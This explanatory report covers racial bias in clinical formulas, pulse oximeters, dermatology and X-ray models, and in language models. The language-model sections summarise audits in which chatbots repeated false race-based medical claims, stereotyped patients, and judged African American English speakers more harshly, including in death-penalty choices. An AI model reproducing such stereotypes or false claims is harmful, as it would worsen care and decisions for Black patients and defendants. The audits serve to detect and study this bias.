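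This argument does not depend on race being biological. Doctors ask whether a woman's relatives have had breast cancer without knowing how much of the added risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings, and Manski thinks they should use race the same way. The argument is also compatible with the existence of structural racism. The three economists extend their model to include earlier disadvantages that make some patients sicker, and conclude that society should prevent these disadvantages while clinicians still use all the information available.

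Several studies suggest that scores that leave out race can be wrong for particular groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a diabetes model that left out race underestimated the risk for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found a reason for such errors that critics of race correction had mostly overlooked. Their paper, *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined what happens when medical records are less complete for Black patients. Obermeyer also led the study of health spending as a measure of illness.

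A record of "no family history" of bowel cancer can mean that no relative had it, or that the patient doesn't know. Suppose 10 of every 100 people in each group have an affected relative, and every white patient knows about it but only half of the Black patients do. Of the 95 Black patients with no recorded history, 5 have an affected relative, compared with none of the 90 white patients. The same record is therefore less reassuring for Black patients, and a model that doesn't use race can't account for this difference.

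The data came from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were more likely than white participants to answer "don't know" about their family history of cancer (7.2% vs. 4.4%) and less likely to report a case in the family (5.9% vs. 8.4%), although cancer was more common among them. A known family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of developing cancer within ten years for white participants, but made no measurable difference for Black participants. A race-blind model applied an odds ratio of 1.26 to everyone.

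Adding race to the model raised the share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, changing who would be screened first. It barely improved the model's ability to rank patients, but made its estimates better calibrated for both groups. Poor records probably explain only part of the effect of adding race, since the race term also picks up differences in screening, access to care and environment.

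### How much accuracy is at stake

Manski and colleagues proved that discarding race cannot help under their assumptions, but their proof does not show how much harm discarding it does. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated this harm for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They assumed that scores using race were accurate, then averaged race out of them. The resulting scores were badly calibrated and underestimated Black patients' risks of heart disease and lung cancer. Yet at least 95% of people would get the same recommendation with either set of scores.

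The people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where treatment does about as much good as harm. For heart disease, using a race-free score gave a net benefit equivalent to correctly treating 388 people with the disease per 10,000, and using race added 2 more. Leaving race out therefore loses only a small benefit, to be weighed against the other objections to race terms. The study did not test newly built race-free scores, which might do better or worse.

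The gain from using race is larger when treatment is scarce, because many people who go untreated then have a risk well above the level at which treatment is worthwhile. If statins were limited to the quarter of patients at highest risk, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients.

Jones, who wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight* with two others, objected that doctors' use of race has effects outside the consultation. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Jones said it "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real". Manski and Mullahy answered that race terms are temporary, to be used only until researchers can measure factors such as pollution and genes directly.

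Manski also doubted that anyone knew how many patients took offence at race terms. Adibi and Sadatsafavi later reported that 75.3% of 994 adults surveyed in 43 countries were comfortable with race or ethnicity in clinical calculators, but only 47.1% with postal codes, which developers sometimes use instead. Many respondents also did not recognise themselves in the racial categories offered.

### Why removal helps in one formula and harms in another

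The proof assumes that one patient's care does not affect another's, which is reasonable for statins but false for donated kidneys. *Predictably unequal* calls predictions "polar" when every patient wants the same result, such as being offered an organ, and "non-polar" when patients want the right advice. Using race to move someone down a waiting list raises a different ethical problem from using it to help that person decide whether to take a drug.

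The kidney multiplier made Black patients look healthier and so delayed their care, while the race term in the cancer model makes them look more at risk and brings screening forward. But Manski and colleagues cite evidence that the kidney multiplier also helped more Black patients get metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors withhold when kidney function seems too low. Other researchers warned that removing the multiplier could lead hospitals to reject more Black kidney donors and give Black patients lower doses of chemotherapy.

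The argument also assumes that the formula predicts the outcome that matters. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that a race term may not help when the label is biased, as it was when hospitals used spending to measure illness. The argument does not apply to the football norms, because they changed the standard for what counted as a loss rather than predicting an outcome. Manski and colleagues treat this "race-norming" as a separate practice.

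By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from the main formulas for kidney function, lung function, heart disease risk and vaginal birth after caesarean. Two societies kept race in formulas for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures because they judged that removing it would make the formulas less accurate, which would be unfair to underserved groups.

The American version of FRAX, the best-known fracture risk calculator, estimates a lower risk for Black patients than for otherwise similar white patients. Vyas and colleagues feared that this would leave Black patients undertreated. Kanis and colleagues defend the calculator, arguing that treatment already differs by race among people with the same predicted risk, and that doctors can detect this difference only if the predictions are accurate.

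## Medical sensors and image models that are less accurate for Black patients

Some inputs to medical formulas are less reliable for Black patients, but the argument for keeping race in those formulas depends on the other inputs being about equally reliable for everyone. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through a fingertip, can show a safe reading for a Black patient whose oxygen is dangerously low. Models that diagnose skin disease have been trained mostly on pictures of light skin, and models that read X-rays can detect a patient's race and may use it as a shortcut in diagnosis. Researchers have measured these errors much more often than they have shown that an error injured a patient.

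### How a pulse oximeter reads oxygen through skin

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs red and infrared light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. A pulse oximeter shines both kinds of light through a finger and measures how much gets through. The part of the signal that rises and falls with the heartbeat comes from arterial blood. The device calculates a ratio,

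R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) / (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

and converts it into a saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.6 gives 95% and an R of 0.8 gives 90%.

Skin pigment still has some effect on the reading after dividing by the steady signal, which should cancel out anything that dims the light by a constant proportion. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, a 2025 experiment on live pigs, found that pigment made the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. If a patient's true saturation is 90% but pigment keeps R at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the device will show 92.5%.

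In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute this bias to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs some of those wavelengths more than others, so darker skin changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. Based on their model, they suggest that single-wavelength sources could reduce the bias.

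### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

Researchers check oximeters against arterial blood samples. An analysis from late 2020 compared about 48,000 pairs of these measurements. At the University of Michigan Hospital, when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients.

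*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) pooled 15 studies of 207,464 hospital patients. Black patients were 1.67 times as likely as white patients to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed. The problem also occurs outside intensive care. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a 2022 study of general wards in veterans' hospitals, found that even when a recent blood test had confirmed the oximeter's accuracy, later readings were more likely to be wrong for Black patients.

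These studies used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin colour with an instrument. They tested five fingertip devices on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. England's National Health Service had supplied these devices to Covid-19 patients at home. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin.

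That small difference had a large effect on who would have received help. The official advice was for patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or lower, one device read above 94% an estimated 62.2% of the time on dark skin and 26.9% of the time on light skin. Across the five devices, the smallest gap between dark and light skin was 5.3 percentage points.

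A difference of one or two points matters this much because many readings are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and a device's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the device is right on average, it will read above 94% about 25% of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, it will do so about 43% of the time. The international standard for accuracy limits the square root of the average squared error to 4 points. The bias would raise this figure only from 3.0 to 3.35, so the device would pass either way.

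Martin and colleagues argue that oximeters do not simply work worse on dark skin. The higher readings also meant fewer false alarms for dark-skinned patients. All five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so in that range the readings for dark-skinned patients could be more accurate.

Other recent tests also had mixed results. The American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) describes a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. Oximeters read too low on average, but 20% of readings were too high, a dangerous error that was more common in patients with dark skin. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 devices on healthy volunteers and found that only 11 read higher on dark skin than on light skin. Hospitals may therefore be able to reduce the problem by choosing different devices. However, Carolyn Hendrickson, first author of the San Francisco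 study, found that oximeter readings were much less certain in critically ill patients than in healthy volunteers.

### What missed readings did to patients

During the pandemic, many American hospitals gave Covid-19 patients the drugs remdesivir and dexamethasone once their blood oxygen saturation fell below 94%. In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied 8,635 patients whose pulse oximeter readings were 94% or higher on arrival. The odds that a blood test showed a need for treatment while the oximeter still read 94% or higher were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

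When the oximeter missed a patient's need for treatment, the median wait was 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours when it detected the need. Patients whose need was missed also had 2.41 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but they were not significantly more likely to die. Once the researchers accounted for missed need, race made no significant further difference to delays or readmissions. Missed need therefore seems to be bad for patients of any race, and it is more common among Black patients.

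The harm may be greater than the study found. Every patient in it had a blood test, which gave doctors a chance to discover the mistake. Patients who never had the test are missing from the data and may have done worse.

Other evidence of injury is weaker. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, found more organ dysfunction and more deaths among patients whose low oxygen the oximeter had missed, but this association does not prove that the oximeter's errors caused them. Parr and colleagues found only four studies that compared outcomes by race. From low-certainty evidence, they concluded that Black patients with undetected low oxygen may get worse treatment than white patients with the same problem.

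Individual cases of harm from inaccurate oximeter readings are hard to identify. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer*, from 2022, quotes the British regulator as saying it was "not aware of any incidents" in which the effect of skin colour on oximeters had harmed a patient's care. The paper points out that doctors may not recognise such an incident, because so many things affect a patient's treatment and outcome.

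Oximeter errors can also affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Clinics often judge its severity by counting the breathing events that lower a patient's oxygen reading. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports a study in which this method detected about 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow measurements in Black participants than in white participants. Some Black patients may therefore be diagnosed with milder sleep apnoea than they have.

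### The FDA's unfinished guidance

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that skin pigment and other factors can cause errors in pulse oximeter readings. In January 2025 it published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance on how manufacturers should test the devices. According to Undark (2025), the draft raises the recommended minimum number of test subjects from 10 to 150, with people of light, medium and dark skin each making up at least a quarter.

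The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it was a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning the FDA will publish it if resources permit. Even the final version will not be binding. In 2013, the FDA also recommended testing on diverse skin tones, but Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries for oximeters cleared since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour.

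Researchers disagree about whether the draft is strict enough. Martin and colleagues point out that it would accept a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, which is about the largest difference they found and was enough to cause many missed cases. In the laboratory comparison, however, only one of the 34 devices met the criteria that researchers expected the FDA to adopt. Those tests used groups of 24 volunteers, and 18 devices could pass or fail depending on who took part. More devices passed with larger groups, so the comparison may make the draft look stricter than it is.

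### Skin-disease models and missing pictures

Models that diagnose skin disease learn from large collections of photographs. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) reports that fair skin often accounts for more than 70% of the images in the standard collections. A model trained on them has few examples of how a disease looks on dark skin.

Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues assembled a more balanced test set, Diverse Dermatology Images, for *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). According to *DDI-CoCo* (2024), the set contains 656 images of 78 diseases, with 208 of light skin, 241 of intermediate skin and 207 of dark skin. Laboratory examination of tissue confirmed every diagnosis. Existing models did worse on these images than on their original test sets, partly because of the dark skin tones and partly because of the uncommon diseases. In the paper's 2022 version, further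 training on the new images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, which suggested that missing data had caused much of the gap.

Skin tone may explain only part of the problem. Patients with dark skin may also have different diseases from those in the training images, which are mostly of cancers and similar growths. A model that fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema may never have learned to recognise eczema on anyone. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing a model trained on cancer images with two general dermatology models, DermLIP and MONET, and with DINOv3, a model trained on ordinary photographs.

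| Model | Accuracy on familiar cancer images | Accuracy on unfamiliar diseases | Gap between best and worst skin-tone groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Accuracy here means the average accuracy across disease categories. Guessing would score about 0.14 on the unfamiliar diseases, so the cancer model did little better than chance on them. The gaps between skin tones, which the researchers measured on Daneshjou's images, were smaller and inconsistent, with the cancer model doing worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 doing worst on the darkest.

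This is weak evidence that the skin-tone gap has gone. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and chance alone will almost always produce some gap between the best and worst groups' scores. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that their skin-tone test was too small for strong conclusions. The effect of unfamiliar diseases is much clearer, and it means adding more pictures of cancer on dark skin would not be enough.

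*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), a paper by the model's developers, reports that SkinGPT-R1 reversed the usual skin-tone gap. Two other models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, had their lowest scores on the darkest of six skin types, at 28.1% and 9.8% respectively.

All of these tests used stored images, so they cannot show whether a model's mistake delayed anyone's treatment. Daneshjou and colleagues note that patients with dark skin are diagnosed with skin cancer at later stages, but researchers had documented that delay before these models existed.

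### Chest X-rays and learned shortcuts

A model can also fail because it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (Brown, 2025), the radiologist Judy Gichoya gives the example of a model that treats an intensive care setting as evidence of disease. Patients in intensive care are usually very ill, so this shortcut works well in tests, but it fails when an equally ill patient has an X-ray elsewhere.

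Models can detect a patient's race, so race could become part of a shortcut. In *Reading Race* (2021), Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. The models succeeded with several kinds of scan, although clinical experts cannot easily tell a patient's race from such images. The version published in 2022 reported scores of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Differences in body mass index and disease explained little of the models' ability to predict race.

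Some of the racial information in medical data comes from faulty sensors. *Bias in vital signs* (2025) trained models to predict ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The models scored 0.72 with saturation measured by a pulse oximeter and 0.60 with saturation measured in arterial blood.

A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured diagnostic errors directly by training models on about 700,000 chest X-rays from three American collections and counting how often the models labelled sick patients as healthy. The models missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients. They also missed it more often in women, in people under 20 and in patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

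Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that flaws in the data could produce the same pattern. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and its mistakes might differ between groups. Different base rates of disease could also explain the unequal error rates.

In 2025, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared a newer, more general chest X-ray model with radiologists and found that the model also missed disease more often in marginalised groups, especially in Black women. Like the 2021 study, this one measured errors on stored X-rays, not injuries to patients.

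Developers can train a model to rely less on race or to make errors at equal rates across groups, but Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that such corrections often stopped working at other hospitals. Suppose a hospital X-rays most of its Black patients on an old machine that produces faint images, and a model misses pneumonia more often in those patients. Engineers lower the threshold for flagging Black patients until the model misses the same share of cases in each group. At a second hospital, all patients are X-rayed on the same new machine and there is no gap to correct, but the lower threshold still gives Black patients more false alarms.

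Gichoya does not think hospitals should wait for a perfect model. She told Brown about an HIV prevention model that improved outcomes for men but not for women, and said she would still use it "because it saves lives" while investigating why women did not benefit.

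## Language models that respond to a person's race, name or dialect

An X-ray model can detect race only from the image, but a language model may find it stated in a patient's notes, or implied by a name or a way of writing. Hospitals are beginning to use large language models for documentation, triage and advice on treatment. These models learn to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, which includes outdated medical claims and accounts of unequal care. Developers then usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Early chatbots repeated false claims about Black patients, but recent studies have had mixed results on whether models recommend worse care for them. Evidence of prejudice is stronger when the only cue to race is African American English.

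### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit changes only a person's stated or implied race and compares the answers. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, express the standard a fair model should meet as

f(x, d₁) = f(x, d₂)

where f is the model's answer, x is the clinical information, and d₁ and d₂ are two descriptions of the patient's race and sex. Because the audit keeps the medical record fixed, it can find only what Bohren and colleagues call direct discrimination. A model could pass and still serve Black patients worse if their records were less complete.

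An audit's result can depend on how the auditor signals race. Developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, so a model might respond cautiously to a prompt about "a 38-year-old Black woman" but differently to one about a patient called Lakisha Washington. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about bias.

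Names also suggest age, class and region, so one name cannot safely represent a whole group. Young and Matthews used two names for each group and found that Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all of the difference came from the name Greg Baker. On a scale of 0 to 10, Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against white men.

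Models also change their answers when nothing in the prompt changes, because they generate text partly at random. When Young and Matthews repeated the same prompts to Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral AI, its decision on whether to give a strong opioid differed in 17.1% of pairs of answers. When they also changed the patient's race or sex, it differed in 18.8%. Someone who saw only the 18.8% figure would greatly overestimate the effect of the patient's identity.

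In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. Some openings clashed with the question, such as a 45-year-old introduced before a case about a newborn, so the researchers call this a stress test. The figure also includes changes after openings that described white patients, so it does not measure bias against Black patients.

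### False claims and stereotypes in early chatbots

Between May and August 2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023). Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race. All four made such claims at least some of the time.

Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended the old race adjustment for kidney function, even when the question did not mention race. They justified it with false statements about Black people's muscle mass. All four chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity only if the question mentioned a Black patient. All four also gave false information about differences in skin thickness.

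The models did better when asked about some well-known racist claims. All correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains on average. GPT-4 correctly answered in every run that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold, but Claude sometimes gave a biological explanation for a supposed difference. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have corrected answers on the most sensitive subjects, although the companies do not disclose enough about their training to confirm this.

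In a 2024 study of stereotypes in GPT-4, Travis Zack and colleagues asked the model to describe patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It made the patient Black 97% of the time, according to Lee and colleagues. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* describes earlier research in which GPT-4 overestimated how common sarcoidosis, HIV and prostate cancer were among Black patients, but was close to the real figure for colon cancer. The model therefore seems to have exaggerated some real differences between groups. Medical students who learned from its cases could come to suspect these diseases too often in Black patients and too rarely in others.

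Zack's team also changed the patient's race in real cases and compared the diagnoses GPT-4 suggested. In *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) repeated both experiments on five newer models. All five still wrote cases whose racial mix differed from that of real patients, despite instructions in the prompt to follow the real distribution. When the models ranked possible diagnoses for ten emergency cases, the patient's race made no significant difference for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2 significant differences, Llama 3.3 had 4 and Grok 3 had 8. With this many tests, one or two could easily be due to chance, but Grok 3's 8 are less likely to be.

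### Emergency triage, dental X-rays and obesity

In emergency triage, staff decide which patients need care first. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 190 real cases, changing only the patient's race and sex, and asked seven models to score each version's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table shows the average scores for Black and white patients. The last column covers all six racial groups in the study.

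| Model | Black men | White men | Black women | White women | Significant effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.47 | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.51 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.90 | 2.83 | 2.86 | 2.87 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.58 | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 2.93 | 3.05 | 3.02 | 3.11 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.33 | 2.73 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.71 | 3.10 | 2.52 | 3.00 | Yes |
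| o3-mini | 2.88 | 2.86 | 2.87 | 2.88 | No |

All five models with a significant race effect gave Black patients higher priority than white patients of the same sex. This is also unequal treatment, but the opposite of what researchers usually find in human care. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning removed the significant race effect in the two Claude models but not in the two GPT-4o models.

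Other studies have found disadvantages for Black patients. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In the first, Omar and colleagues examined 1.7 million answers that nine models gave about emergency cases. The models recommended invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often when the prompt described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. In the second, four leading models proposed worse psychiatric treatment when the prompt stated the patient's race, although their diagnoses changed little.

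Models may also respond to circumstances that are more common among Black patients. Young and Matthews describe a 2026 triage study by Jarrett and colleagues that compared the priority models gave patients with what later happened to them. Mentioning homelessness, drug use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race did not. Such a model could still put Black patients at a disadvantage if they were more likely to be homeless.

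Saravi and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 705 dental X-rays. The text with each X-ray described the same symptoms and differed only in the patient's race and sex. Gemini recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients than for white patients, by 0.026 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving about one patient in 38 up by one category. Claude also recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black patients and gave them a slightly worse prognosis.

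The answers differed far more between models than they did with a patient's stated race or sex. When the prompt did not state the patient's race or sex, Gemini's main diagnosis was an impacted tooth for 85.1% of the X-rays, compared with 2.6% for Claude. Saravi and colleagues did not check which answers were correct, so they cannot tell whether the small racial differences would have harmed anyone. They also found that writing "Not stated" in the fields for race and sex, instead of leaving the fields out, changed GPT-5.4's confidence on 369 X-rays, so an audit's results can depend on which neutral prompt it uses.

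Questions that compare two people tend to produce clearer racial patterns. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. Most of the chatbots usually chose the Black child over the white child. Obesity is more common among Black children in the United States, so the chatbots may have been repeating a true average, even though the prompt described the two children as alike in every other way.

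Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, made ten models assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to either Black or white patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the average score on the race tests was 0.61. The models that made these associations also tended to make stereotyped choices when asked, for example, which of two invented patients would follow medical advice. But these tests did not let a model answer that race was irrelevant. The results show that models have learned racial stereotypes, but the tests did not measure how often those stereotypes affect advice about a single patient whose symptoms are known.

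### Pain treatment by doctors and by models

Doctors cannot measure pain directly, so they judge it from what patients say and how patients behave. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism*, a review of pain research, describes a study in which Black emergency patients with broken limbs were less likely to receive painkillers than white patients who reported similar pain. In the experiments reported in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012), both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. The researchers traced this assumption more to beliefs about social status and hardship than to race itself.

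Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) examined one possible cause in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*. White medical students and residents read about a Black patient and a white patient, rated their pain and recommended treatment. They then judged statements about biological differences between Black and white people, many of them false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. The researchers judged the accuracy of the treatment recommendations against the advice of ten experienced physicians, most of whom recommended a narcotic for both patients, according to the University of Virginia. About half of the trainees endorsed false beliefs, and this group rated the Black patient's pain lower and recommended less accurate treatment. The others rated the Black patient's pain higher but showed no racial bias in treatment.

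Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave the same test to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro and compared their answers with those of 222 of the trainees. The trainees endorsed 12% of the false statements on average, GPT-4 endorsed 9% and Gemini 24%. Neither the trainees nor the models rated Black patients' pain significantly lower overall. People and models that endorsed more of the false statements were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating, although this estimate was very imprecise.

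As a group, the trainees rated the two patients about equally on paper, but real Black patients receive less pain treatment. A model that does well on written cases could therefore still produce unequal care in a hospital.

Young and Matthews cite a 2021 study that found significant differences by race and gender in how two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, treated pain in written cases. Another study, published online in 2024, found no effect of race on GPT-4's or Gemini's answers in 40 real cases. But it stated the patients' race explicitly and did not measure how often the models changed their answers by chance. Young and Matthews designed their November 2026 audit to address both problems.

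The researchers began with four small models that hospitals can run on their own computers, and six cases of acute pain, including a broken leg and a kidney stone. Each patient was a man or woman from one of four racial groups, and the prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name. In a trial run, the prompt included the patient's own pain rating, but two of the models copied that number every time, so the researchers replaced it with a description of the patient's behavior. In this first study, no racial or sex difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

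The second study tested 24 configurations of 17 models, running some models with reasoning both on and off. It added 50 clinician-written cases, which the researchers ran on 17 of the configurations. They compared each group with white men on the same cases. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. The table shows how precisely the 50 cases measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Largest difference from white men | Largest difference the data could not rule out |
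|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, from 0 to 10 | 0.17 points | 0.25 points |
| Share of answers offering an opioid | 10.3 percentage points | 16.3 percentage points |
| Share of answers recommending the high dose | 9.7 percentage points | 15.7 percentage points |

A quarter of a point is too small to matter clinically, so the pain ratings are good evidence of equal treatment in these cases. The evidence on opioids is weaker. In an emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid. The audit could not rule out differences larger than this gap of 11 percentage points. Its first study, which had only six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

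Six differences were significant under a less strict correction applied separately within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. In one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Averaged across men and women, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients' when the prompt stated their race, and 12 did so when it gave only a name. Young and Matthews suggest that developers may have trained the models to take particular care when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

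The choice of model affected the recommended dose much more than the patient's identity did. For white men whose race was stated, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and the smallest Llama model in 93%. The same version of Gemma recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers used it through a commercial service than when they ran a compressed copy on their own computer.

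The audit gave models an easier task than they would face in a hospital, with short cases and brief answers in a fixed format. According to the clinician who wrote the 50 cases, the right answer was always to offer the low dose, so the audit could not test whether models refuse opioids fairly when refusal is appropriate. Many of the models were small or old, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. The newest was Beam, a large model released in October 2026. There seems to be no published audit of the strongest models available in late 2026.

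### African American English and criminal judgments

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by their use of it. They showed models texts such as tweets, written in either African American English or standard American English, and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. In one pair of texts, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in African American English and "feel too real" in standard American English.

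The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They compared the adjectives the models linked to each dialect with the stereotypes of Black people that white and other Americans had reported in surveys since 1933. The words that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the most common stereotypes in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. Overall, the adjectives the models linked to the dialect were more negative than the stereotypes recorded in any of the surveys.

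When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models were much more positive. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it only used the dialect. Developers had trained both models on human ratings, which seems to have improved what the models wrote about Black people without removing the prejudice against the dialect. Larger models were no less prejudiced against it than smaller ones.

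Hofmann and colleagues tested the models with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against errors could explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered stronger ones.

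The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about the speakers. The models matched people who used African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. In another test, the models had to choose whether to impose the death penalty on defendants who had all committed first-degree murder. They imposed it significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

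People make similar judgements. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English. But the models had much less information than a real court would have. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes the decisions as "based only on how they speak". The results show that dialect can influence a model's judgement when it has almost no other information, but not how much dialect would matter alongside witnesses and physical evidence.

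*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) has since applied the same method to housing decisions, using four varieties of English, two of them from Nigeria. The newest model in the original court experiments was GPT-4, so it is unclear how current models would decide the same cases. The pain audit does not settle this, because it tested stated race and names but not dialect.

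## Police face recognition and wrongful arrests

Errors in face recognition have put people in jail. Public reports describe at least 17 people whom American police arrested after the software suggested the wrong person, and most of them were Black. Some software is more likely to confuse two Black people than two white people, but the arrests also depended on which photographs police searched and how little they checked the match afterwards.

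### From a camera still to a list of candidates

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which often comes from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It compares this template with the template of every photograph in a gallery, such as a state's arrest and driver's licence photos, and gives each photograph a similarity score. It then lists the photographs with the highest scores.

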